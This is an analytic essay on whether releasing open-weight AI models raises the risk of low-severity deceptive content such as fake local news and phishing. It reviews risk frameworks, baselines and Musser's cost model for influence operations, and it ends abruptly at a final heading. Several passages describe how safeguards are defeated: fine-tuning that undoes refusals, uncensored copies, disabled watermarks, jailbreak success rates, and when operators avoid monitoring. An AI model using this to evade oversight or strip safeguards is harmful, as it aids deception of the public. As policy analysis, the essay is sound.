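# Open and Closed AI Models and the Misuse Risk of Low-Severity Deceptive Content

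## What separates open from closed models, and low-severity from catastrophic misuse

An open-weight AI model, or open model, is one whose weights (the trained numbers that determine how it responds) anyone can download, run and modify. Users can reach a closed model only through its owner's service, where the owner can refuse requests, monitor use and ban accounts. Since 2019, developers, researchers and governments have argued over how much open release adds to misuse, and the answer depends a good deal on the kind of misuse.

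Suppose one person runs a string of websites that pass for local newspapers and wants a language model to rewrite several hundred articles a day, taken from real outlets, with a political slant. Another person wants to make a biological weapon and needs help with a laboratory step. The owner of a closed model may turn both away, but nobody can do so if they run an open model on their own machines. One slanted article does almost no harm, and its publisher could have written it by hand, while one good answer about the weapon might contribute to a great many deaths. Does it matter, then, whether the fake newspapers use an open or a closed model? Should the people who decide on model releases judge that harm by the standard they apply to catastrophic uplift, meaning help that makes a mass-casualty or similarly extreme act more likely to succeed?

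### What a download removes

The owner of a closed model can step in at several points. It can require an account and check who is behind it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that it can also limit how fast a user sends requests, monitor those requests, and block the user at any time. The model may refuse a request because its developer trained it to, or a classifier (a separate program that sorts text into permitted and forbidden) may stop the request or the reply. Records of past use can reveal patterns that no single request would, such as four hundred rewriting jobs a day from one account. The owner can also put a hidden mark in the output so that others can recognise it later.

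Once someone downloads a model's weights, the owner can no longer apply sign-up checks, monitoring, bans or classifiers to that copy, because all of these need control over access, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute. Labelling becomes voluntary, because whoever runs the model also runs the code that would add the mark. Refusal training stays in the weights, but a user can undo it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. Developers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous material in ways that resist fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse the unlearning, according to the November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

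Filtering dangerous material out of the training data holds up better than other safeguards once a model has been downloaded, because the model never acquires the knowledge. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that filtering works better against complex harmful abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Writing plausible news prose is surely one of the simple ones. A developer can leave out papers on pathogens and still have a useful model, but preventing a model from learning to write a convincing local news story would leave it unable to write much else.

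Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, sorted the consequences of open release into five distinctive properties:

1. Broader access. The weights are available to practically anyone, since limits on who may use them are hard to enforce.
2. Greater customisability. Users can adapt the model far more freely than a closed service allows. The fake-newspaper operator could tune it to a particular paper's house style, or tune its refusals away.
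3. Local use. The model runs on the user's own hardware and no data goes back to the developer, which appeals to hospitals and banks and, for other reasons, to misusers.
4. No recall. A developer can stop offering the weights but cannot revoke the copies already made.
5. Weak monitoring. The developer does not, by default, see what anyone does with the model.

Kapoor and colleagues attribute the benefits of open models to the same properties. These benefits are more innovation and competition, easier scientific study, and a say for more people in what models may do. They define a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the training data and code are not released or the licence forbids some uses. "Open-weight" is therefore a weaker term than "open-source". Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) surveyed sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the account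 of its training data that the standard open-source definition requires. Licences do little to restore control. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite the alleged use of Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

In practice, the line between open and closed models is less sharp than it appears in these lists. Many people run open models on rented machines or through hosting companies, and Kapoor and colleagues note that a specialised host knows which models its customers use and could work with developers to police their use. Running a large model in complete privacy is expensive. Solaiman and colleagues put the processors needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally at $200,000 or more at early-2025 prices, whereas a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 would run on a personal computer. If a small model is enough to rewrite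 an article, that difference favours the publisher of fake news over the weapon-maker.

Closed models can also be misused. Attackers given ten attempts still got past the safeguards of leading models about half the time, according to figures that Bengio and colleagues collected from developers. A model's owner can also stop only the misuse it recognises. Kapoor and colleagues raise this difficulty for software security, where a search for flaws may be part of an attack or a defence. The difficulty is at least as great for deceptive text, because "rewrite this article in a livelier style" is an ordinary request that need not reveal that the result will appear under an invented byline. Closed access probably protects least against the misuse that looks most like normal work.

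### What makes a deception low in severity

"Low-severity deceptive content" here means false or misleading material that does little harm per item and whose total harm depends on volume and reach. Severity has at least five components, which can vary independently. Harm per item is the harm one piece does to one person who takes it in. Volume is the number of items, and reach is the number of people who see each one. Reversibility is whether a correction, a refund or forgetting can undo the effect. Visibility is whether victims, or anyone else, can tell that harm has occurred.

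The first three multiply, roughly. If an operator puts out *N* items, each reaching *r* people, with an average harm *h* to each person reached, then

total harm ≈ *N* × *r* × *h*.

A language model most directly increases *N*. It may also raise *h* if it writes more persuasively than the operator would. It does much less for *r*, which depends on distribution through accounts, sites, advertising and influencers. Even ten thousand articles do no harm to readers if nobody reads them. The formula is only a first approximation, since some harms, such as a general loss of trust in news, may not add up item by item.

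An average can also obscure large losses to a few people. If a swindler sends 100,000 messages and one recipient in 10,000 pays $500, the average loss is only five cents a message, but ten people have each lost $500. Those victims eventually learn of their loss, while the reader of a slanted article may never learn that it misled them, so a lack of reported harm is weaker evidence about propaganda than about theft.

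The usual terms for deception classify it by motive rather than by severity. Disinformation is falsehood that someone spreads in order to deceive. Misinformation is falsehood that people pass on without that intent, although some writers use the word for both. The same story can begin as disinformation and become misinformation when a reader who believes it shares it. Fraud is deception for money or some other gain at the victim's expense. Any of these can do little harm or a lot. An invented quotation from a council candidate, on a site with forty readers, is an election falsehood of very low severity. A false notice that polling stations have moved, sent to thousands of voters on the morning of a close election, is also an election falsehood, but each person harmed loses a vote that can't be restored after the polls close, and the result may stand for years. A release policy that treats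 "election disinformation" as a single category would have to cover both cases.

### From fake news to biology and cyber

The debate over releasing language models began with low-severity misuse. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, but withheld the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) listed the dangers as misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). The list did not include biological weapons. OpenAI released progressively larger versions that year, with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social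 Impacts of Language Models*, 2019).

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 to allow time for study. It acknowledged from the start that others could reproduce the model, and students at two universities did so within months. During the delay, OpenAI's partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model. It also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

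The value of that finding depends on where the researchers looked. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential misusers into people with little skill, people able to build a tool such as a spam program, and well-funded groups such as state-sponsored ones. They monitored public forums and found some talk of spam and phishing but no sign of working code. They said that states and sophisticated criminals would be harder to detect. They also judged that GPT-2 could not yet produce convincing template messages consistently without heavy human supervision, so the lack of misuse may reflect the model's weakness as much as the safety of releasing it. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had staged the release of its own text generator, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the care but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

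In February 2023 Meta offered a much stronger model, LLaMA, to approved researchers, and within days the full weights were on a public file-sharing network. That June two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about spam, fraud, malware and harassment. Their letter, in the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), says that OpenAI's closed ChatGPT refused to write a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son in need of money, while LLaMA complied. This shows a real difference in safeguards but much less about harm, since a swindler can write such a note unaided in five minutes, and the senators themselves complained that people had used ChatGPT for phishing and financial fraud. Meta still made the weights of the next version, Llama 2, openly available the same year.

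Attention then moved towards extreme harms. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues still listed disinformation and scams alongside biological and cyber attacks. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added protections to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. By 2026 much of the dispute over open models concerned hacking. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model able to build complete cyberattacks on its own, in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but AISI also reported that safeguards had hardly impeded its tests of earlier open models. Mozilla reports that Washington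 debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### How far open models trail

In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that open models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Later measurements are tighter. The newest, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), takes the best open model's score on a general index of ability and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The comparison leaves out models that companies have not released, so open models are probably further behind the true frontier.

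Other measures of general ability agree fairly well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, and Mozilla calculated a lag of about 4.4 months from the length of task that models can complete. The lag looks longer for cyber abilities. AISI estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a lag of six to seven months for October. The methods differ too much to show whether the gap is closing. None of these studies measured deceptive writing, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities.

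The lag between closed and open models gives defenders against cyberattacks time to prepare before an ability that only closed models have becomes available without safeguards. It gives no such time for an ability that open models already have. The full GPT-2, whose text readers rated almost seven out of ten for credibility, has been free to download since 2019. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card in August 2025 matched the best performance of a year earlier or less. If that has held, the publisher of fake local news can now run something close to the best closed model of late 2025 on a home computer, and holding back the next open release would not take it away.

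## Frameworks for judging the added risk of an open release

Analysts use the term marginal risk for the risk a release adds beyond what closed models, earlier open models and older tools already create. For example, a new open model adds very little for a publisher of fake local news who already runs a model that is good enough. The baseline is the situation analysts compare the release with. In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that a high-level consensus had formed in favour of judging openness by marginal risk. People who accept this principle can still reach opposite conclusions about the same model, because they choose different baselines or lack the evidence to make the comparison.

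### Six steps and two worked cases

Kapoor and colleagues drew their framework from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of setting out who might attack a system, by what means, and what stands in their way. An analyst works through six steps separately for each kind of misuse:

1. Threat identification. Name the misuse, the people who would attempt it, their resources and their method.
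2. Existing risk. Establish how much of this harm occurs without open models.
3. Existing defences. Find out what already limits the harm, such as spam filters, laws or moderation by platforms, and how well it works.
4. Evidence of marginal risk. Show what open models add, given the existing risk and defences.
5. Ease of defence. Work out how readily defenders could adapt, perhaps with the same models.
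6. Uncertainty and assumptions. State what the conclusion depends on, such as a forecast of what models will cost or be able to do.

Existing defences can substantially change the estimate of added risk. Kapoor and colleagues point out that email filters catch phishing messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. A model may therefore increase the amount of phishing text more than it increases harm, at least where filters check the sender or link rather than the prose.

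One of the two cases Kapoor and colleagues work through is automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software. Hackers and states had such tools long before language models, including "fuzzers", which feed a program odd inputs until it breaks. Defenders use the same tools, and many firms pay outsiders to report flaws. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had automated the search with an open model. They also tested the closed ChatGPT and the open Llama 2 on a recently discovered flaw, and both detected it. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically.

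That assessment dates from February 2024. In April 2026, two closed models showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded, and an open model, GLM-5.3, can now build complete cyberattacks. The method may be as good as it was, but the assessment of cyber risk needs to be redone.

The other case is non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual pictures of real people made or altered without their consent. This abuse also predates current AI. People used Photoshop, and a Telegram bot produced more than 100,000 such images with cruder techniques. Kapoor and colleagues nevertheless found considerable marginal risk. Users can tune an open image model to one person's likeness, and people with no skill can then use the result. The safeguards are easy to get round, many of these models run on a phone or laptop, and there were already several documented incidents with real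 victims. Defence also looked hard because nobody can recall the models, though platforms can act against tuned versions and the images.

Harm outside the catastrophic class can therefore depend heavily on openness. But faked intimate images are a poor guide to the risk from slanted news articles. They do far more harm to the person depicted, and they can do it even if only a single classroom sees them. Making one also requires a model tuned to a particular face, and the owner of a closed model can often recognise the request as abuse. A publisher of fake local news can use an untuned model and an innocent-looking request, but needs thousands of readers. If these differences explain why openness was judged to matter for intimate images, it should matter much less for fake news.

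### What earlier studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues then graded seven published studies against the six steps, one study for each kind of misuse. Six of the studies were incomplete. The four on targeted phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons offered no evidence of marginal risk, and the two on voice-cloning scams and intimate imagery offered some. The gap in evidence at that time was therefore at least as large for the most catastrophic misuse as for the least serious.

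The one complete study concerned child sexual abuse material. Its researchers found that realistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of such material on the forums they examined. They traced most of the generated images to one family of open models, Stable Diffusion, and documented how users disabled its watermark. None of the other studies both measured the harm before it had grown and linked it to particular models.

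Kapoor and colleagues reviewed Musser's 2023 cost model for disinformation. They found that it stated the threat and its assumptions clearly, and they accepted its evidence that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. But they found that it did not address how much demand there is for such content, whether the content influences readers, or whether open models help it get past existing defences. It also left out the cost of distribution, which includes maintaining false accounts and keeping moderators from detecting them. Kapoor and colleagues think this cost probably exceeds the cost of writing, which is plausible, though they give no figures. Total harm depends on the number of items, their reach and the harm per person, and Musser's study covered only the number of items.

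They add that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it does not establish whether open models increase the risk. The paper's 25 authors, most of them at universities and non-profit bodies, include employees of Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face and Mozilla AI, which have a stake in open models.

Kapoor and colleagues concede that their framework provides no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risk, or to count what society loses when a developer withholds a model. They also concede that it covers only known kinds of misuse, and that it can show why developers and platforms need to work together but cannot make them do so. The six steps help an analyst find missing evidence, for instance that nobody has measured how many people read the fake articles. But they have no common unit and no rule for combining the answers, so two analysts could complete all six carefully and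 still disagree tenfold about the size of the risk.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the extra risk from open models, compared with closed ones, as unclear. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found that most organisations do not take even the first step of systematically listing the ways people might misuse their systems.

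### The US government's review of 2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, reviewed open models at the president's request and published its conclusions in July 2024. It took its definition of marginal risk from Kapoor and colleagues. Its findings differ sharply between types of deceptive and abusive content.

NTIA's *Societal Risks and Well-Being* is firmest on intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The agency found that open models increase the risk over both closed models and older technology, because they let people produce so much so quickly that platforms and police cannot keep up. It acknowledged that closed models also produce such material, including the faked images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024, but open models generated most of it.

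The agency was less sure about political deepfakes, meaning faked recordings or videos of politicians. It wrote that open models had introduced some marginal risk to elections, but might not make matters substantially worse, since people could already make deepfakes with closed models. It gave examples involving both kinds of model. The robocalls that imitated President Biden and discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary used a proprietary voice-cloning model. In India, campaigners used open models to make synthetic videos that addressed voters by name. Observers feared mass confusion, but some accounts after the election reported that the technology had helped politicians reach voters in the country's 22 official languages.

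NTIA called the assessments of written disinformation "mixed". It accepted that people were already using open models to produce such material and that more people could now do so. It also reported the counterargument that writing is not the bottleneck in a successful campaign. If that is right, the added risk depends largely on whether the volume of material can overwhelm platforms and other gatekeepers, and the agency noted that some researchers doubt it can. It heard similar doubts about misinformation, which by some accounts mainly reaches people who look for it.

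The agency's confidence thus depended on the evidence for each harm, not on how severe the harm was. Its findings also don't fit well with a policy based on model size. The review focused on models with at least 10 billion parameters, but for social harms the agency had to extrapolate from smaller ones. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which it names as a source of abusive imagery, has 860 million parameters, so a rule for large models would not have covered it.

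NTIA's *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits* concludes that models were changing too fast to tell whether open ones add more risk than benefit overall. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights at that time, but to collect and evaluate evidence and keep the option of restricting some classes of model later. According to the NTIA summary, the evidence could not establish either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

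### A framework with stricter triggers for open models

A more recent framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that developed GLM-5.3 and releases open models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) sets out four dimensions for judging a release.

Deployment environment covers where and under what oversight people will run the model. For an open model, that could be anywhere, with no oversight. Threat source covers who or what might cause harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's own. They stress that these groups help one another. For example, a professional team can strip out the safeguards and publish an uncensored model (an altered copy that seldom refuses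 requests), which ordinary users can then download. Enabling capability covers what the model can do. For an open model, an analyst should measure the most a well-resourced team could get out of it by fine-tuning, rather than how the released version behaves. The remaining dimension, societal resilience, is a society's capacity to withstand and recover from the harm, for example through fact-checking skills or security infrastructure.

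A release crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what resilience can absorb. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement rather than a separate test for each dimension, so the framework, like the six steps, does not measure the size of the added risk. It is also difficult to apply in practice, because published weights are available to resilient and fragile societies alike, and the same model may be tolerable only in the more resilient ones.

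Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because monitoring and restricted access reduce some of a closed model's risk and an open release removes those safeguards. This argument is persuasive for requests that a closed model's owner would recognise and stop, but weaker for a request to rewrite a news article, where the safeguards offer little protection. By their own reasoning, the standards for open and closed models should differ less where closed safeguards do little.

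Each model falls into one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights because the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for uncensored or maliciously tuned versions. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. A model enters the red zone when it crosses a "red line", an outcome the framework treats as unacceptable. Large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation have their own red line, alongside those for cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, and loss of control over AI. The red lines come from a companion framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI.

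Deception can therefore count as a red line here, but only at large scale. For smaller operations, Tse and colleagues argue that users of open models can leave their output unmarked, which makes fake material harder for platforms and fact-checkers to spot. They conclude that openness lowers the cost of manipulation campaigns and increases their reach. The effect on reach would depend on platforms detecting the marks and acting on them, and Tse and colleagues cite no campaign that reached more people because its text was unmarked.

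They also base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one at the same level needs standard tests, and one well below them needs only light measures. This makes sense for abilities that become dangerous near the frontier, but it provides little protection against fake local news, since a model well below the frontier may already write well enough to produce it.

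Tse and colleagues cite Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. The company let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations. The delay gave defenders some warning, but tests by Fasano and colleagues showed that it did not make the safeguards durable.

### One release, three baselines

Every framework so far leaves the analyst to choose what to compare a release with. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list several options: human performance, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reduces the choice to two types: a world without modern AI and a world that includes the riskiest models already available. It finds that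 developers do not consistently specify which they use.

The estimated added risk of an open release depends heavily on what the release is compared with. Suppose a developer is about to publish an open model called Heron, and a publisher of fake local newspapers has a fixed monthly budget. That budget buys 200 usable articles from human writers. With closed models it buys 4,500, because their owners occasionally ban the publisher's account and interrupt the work. It buys 4,800 with last year's best open model and 5,000 with Heron.

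| Baseline | Articles a month without Heron | Articles Heron adds | What the comparison measures |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| No AI | 200 | 4,800 | The change that AI as a whole has made |
| Closed models only | 4,500 | 500 | The difference that open access makes |
| Last year's open models | 4,800 | 200 | The effect of withholding Heron now |

Heron's effect on output depends on the baseline. It multiplies output by 25 compared with no AI, raises it by 11% compared with closed models alone, and raises it by 4% compared with last year's open models. A platform that must handle all of the content has good reason to use the no-AI baseline. A government considering whether models of this ability should ever have been open needs the comparison with closed models, even though such models are already open. Heron's developer can decide only about Heron, so it learns most from the comparison with last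 year's open models.

The figures so far measure the number of articles, not the harm they cause. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for using marginal rather than total risk where AI worsens an existing danger, but says analysts should state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Suppose the fake newspapers attract 50,000 article views a month, however many articles they carry. The average article gets 250 views with human writers and ten with Heron. Total exposure is the same, so Heron adds almost no harm against any of the three baselines unless its articles mislead more effectively. If the extra articles instead bring in more readers through search engines, the harm grows. For this kind of misuse, measuring readership could matter more than choosing a baseline.

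A comparison with existing models is fair only if misusers would use those models instead. Williams and colleagues set out three conditions for this, in the related case of a company that relaxes its safeguards because a rival has weaker ones. Misusers must know about the alternative, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues doubt that these conditions hold for someone seeking a biological weapon, who might stick with a well-known model and never discover a more dangerous one. But a publisher of fake news can try ten models in an afternoon and judge the results by reading them, so the assumption of easy substitution seems much safer for low-severity text than for weapons.

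The added risk of a real release also depends on the baseline. Before OpenAI published its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model and about level with the leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Compared with those open models, the release added little. But the best models on the test, open and closed, were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. An analyst who compared each release only with the last could have missed how high all the scores had risen.

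### The ratchet objection

The ratchet objection to marginal analysis is that small increases can compound. Heron's 4% looks negligible, and the developer of the next model may be able to say the same of its own increase, using Heron as the baseline. If each release adds 4% to the total left by the one before, the total doubles in 18 releases without any developer doing anything that looks reckless.

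The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that increases in risk that each appear acceptable can compound into a substantial rise in total risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies this to open models, calling it a "slippery slope" to judge each open release against the previous one. Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which standards could slide. In the "boiling frog" case, many companies each make a small, defensible concession. In a race to the bottom, one careless company resets the baseline for all the others at once. In October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks already referred in some way to competitors' models when judging their own.

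The forum post *Marginal Risk is BS* is blunter. It treats the whole concept as an excuse and compares AI developers to a virus laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. One commenter suggested that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be roughly a third to a tenth of the total. A reply gives a counterexample with three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, with all three developers and 1 − 0.2², or 96%, with only two. The third developer therefore adds only 3.2 percentage points of risk, despite being 80% likely to cause a disaster on its own.

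If ten open models can write fake news articles equally well, removing any one changes nothing, so each has a marginal risk of zero. Yet together they may have left the owners of closed models unable to stop the articles' publisher. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who gets cancer after working in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two would have been enough. Each mine's owner can argue that precautions at that mine would have made no difference, but some courts would hold all the owners liable anyway.

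There are good arguments for marginal analysis. Even Williams and colleagues call it sensible in general, and marginal risk is usually easier to measure than total risk. Regulators in other fields use it too. For example, a principle in European transport requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the best existing one. OpenAI and Anthropic have also both argued that strict safeguards achieve little if a rival offers the same dangerous ability without them. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company would relax its safeguards only if this did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and it would announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. A developer of open models could announce such a change, but cannot promise to remain more protective once users can remove the safeguards.

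The better answer to the ratchet is to measure every release against the same early date and set a limit on total added risk in advance. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* similarly recommends that developers state their baseline and prepare to reduce aggregate risk before it becomes unacceptable. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release. Neither proposal settles who would enforce a limit on total risk when dozens of companies in several countries contribute to it.

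The objection that small increases in risk add up matters more where further gains in ability could still greatly increase harm. A series of small gains might eventually enable some group to build a biological weapon, so the total deserves close attention even when each gain is tiny. For routine deceptive text, the largest increase in risk probably came when the first competent models became an alternative to human writers. Once a model writes a local news story as well as a hurried reporter, better prose adds little risk. A model that was markedly more persuasive than people would add more, because it would increase the harm per reader as well as the number of articles.

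## Cost models of producing deceptive text

A language model is an alternative to human writers only if it saves money or trouble. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) was the first explicit attempt to calculate that saving for text. Micah Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), considered an influence operation (an organised, usually covert effort to shift opinion by deceptive means) that needs a large number of short social media posts. Its operator can pay people to write them, use a closed model and risk being caught, or run an open model. Musser calculated how much the operator saves by using a model, and how much a closed model's owner can reduce that saving by monitoring.

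### The quantities in Musser's model

| Symbol | Meaning | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| *w* | Hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 | $5.47 |
| *L* | Posts a person writes in an hour | 5 to 25 | 15 |
| *α* | How many times faster a person can prompt for and review a post than write one | 2 to 10 | 6 |
| *IC* | Inference cost, the cost of running the model for one output | $0.0006 to $0.024 | about $0.01 |
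| *P* | Penalty, the cost of getting back to work after a detection | 0.5*w* to 2*w* | $6.84 |
| *p* | Usable-output rate, the share of outputs the operator can post after at most a light edit | chosen case by case | |
| *λ* | Detection rate, the chance per output that a closed model's owner notices the misuse and acts | chosen case by case | |

The wages and writing speeds come from press reports on Russian operations. Job advertisements from 2014 and 2015 for the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake social media accounts, imply a wage of up to $9.53 an hour. In 2022 a reporter for the St Petersburg outlet *Fontanka* got a job offer from an apparently related group, which paid as little as $1.41 an hour and expected 200 comments a shift.

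Musser had less evidence for *α*, and took its range from studies of programmers using tools that suggest code. *α* also depends partly on the operator's habits. Someone who edits patiently makes more of the outputs usable, which raises *p*, but gets through fewer of them in an hour, which lowers *α*. For the penalty, Musser assumes that getting round a ban, for instance by opening a new account, takes between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time.

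### When a closed model is worth the risk

A post written by a person costs the hourly wage divided by the number of posts written in an hour:

*w* / *L*.

With a model, a person still reviews every output before posting it. If only half are usable, the reviewer reads two for each one that goes out, so the cost of producing and reviewing an output has to be divided by *p*. For an open model, a usable post therefore costs

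(*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*) / *p*,

plus a share of any fixed cost of setting up or fine-tuning the model. For a monitored closed model, each output also carries the risk of a penalty. The average cost of that risk is *Pλ*, so a usable post costs

(*w*/(*αL*) + *IC* + *Pλ*) / *p*.

Let *p*₁ be the closed model's usable-output rate and *p*₂ the open model's. To keep the algebra short, write *c* for *w*/(*αL*) + *IC*, assume both models cost the same to run, and leave out the fixed cost. The closed model is cheaper when

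(*c* + *Pλ*) / *p*₁ < *c* / *p*₂.

Multiplying both sides by *p*₁ and subtracting *c* gives Musser's condition:

*Pλ* < *c*(*p*₁ − *p*₂) / *p*₂.

The left side is what monitoring costs the operator per output, on average. The right side is the cost of the wasted work that the better model avoids. An operator will tolerate occasional bans if the closed model produces far fewer posts that the reviewer has to discard. As *p*₂ approaches *p*₁, the closed model saves less of this work, so even a small risk of a ban makes the open model cheaper. The closed model's owner may then drive the operator off its service, but the campaign continues at almost the same cost. If the open model is at least as good, the operator has no financial reason to accept any monitoring.

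The same algebra gives the most that monitoring can add to the cost of a campaign of *n* usable posts before the operator switches:

*n* × *c* × (1/*p*₂ − 1/*p*₁).

This expression includes neither the penalty nor the detection rate. If the owner catches more misuse or makes each ban more costly to get around, the operator leaves sooner, but the limit stays the same. The limit rises only if the gap between the two models widens or reviewing becomes more expensive.

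### Ten million posts at the midpoints

A campaign of ten million posts would be comparable in size to state operations. Using datasets that Twitter released between 2018 and 2021, Musser estimated that Russian operations had posted about 5 million inauthentic tweets and Serbian operations about 17 million.

At the midpoint values, a person paid $5.47 an hour writes 15 posts in that time, at about 36 cents a post. Ten million posts cost about $3.65 million. A person working with a model processes 90 outputs an hour, at 6.1 cents of labour each, and running the model adds a cent per output. If 75% of the closed model's outputs are usable, each usable post costs 9.4 cents and the campaign costs about $0.94 million without monitoring. If 70% of the open model's outputs are usable, the campaign costs about $1.01 million.

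Monitoring can therefore raise the operator's costs by only about $67,000 before the operator switches to an open model. That is 2.5% of the $2.7 million that the closed model saves compared with human writers. The operator would switch at a detection rate of about 0.074%, or one output in 1,350. The limit would rise to $472,000 if the open model produced usable posts only half the time, and fall to about $13,000 if it produced them 74% of the time.

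### Musser's results and one that does not fit

Musser drew 10,000 random sets of values from the ranges in the table and calculated the results for each. The averages, with 95% intervals, include these:

- A model becomes cheaper than human writers once about 25% of its outputs are usable (12% to 51%).
- A model with 75% usable outputs and no monitoring saves about $3 million over ten million posts ($430,000 to $9.4 million).
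- If no open model is available, the owner of such a closed model must detect at least 4% of outputs to deter the operator completely (0.9% to 12%).
- If $600 of fine-tuning makes an open model as good as a closed one with a 0.1% detection rate, the open model is cheaper for campaigns of more than about 130,000 posts (38,000 to 420,000).

The midpoints give somewhat lower figures, with a break-even rate of 19%, a deterrent detection rate of 3% and a switch to the fine-tuned model at about 75,000 posts. The intervals are wide, but they reflect only uncertainty about the values in the table, not about whether operators behave as the model assumes. The break-even rate depends almost entirely on how much faster people review than write. Wages and writing speed account for much more of the uncertainty in the savings. The cost of running the model has little effect on any result.

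Musser's estimate of the maximum cost that monitoring can impose also appears to be wrong for the case of 75% and 70% usable outputs. The paper gives $740,000, with an interval from $44,000 to $3.0 million. The condition derived above gives $67,000 at the midpoints and about $96,000 when averaged over the full ranges. Even the most expensive combination of wage, writing speed, review speed and inference cost gives only $930,000, so the upper end of the interval can't come from this condition.

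The $740,000 figure also conflicts with another passage in the paper, where Musser puts the limit below $250,000 when both models produce usable posts more than half the time and the open model is 90% as good as the closed one. With usable rates of 75% for the closed model and 70% for the open one, the open model is 93% as good, so the limit should be lower still. CSET's *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists*, Musser's summary for policymakers, does not repeat the $740,000 figure, and no corrected version of the paper appears to be public. The smaller figure strengthens Musser's conclusion that monitoring imposes little cost when a good open model is available.

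### The example at 2026 prices

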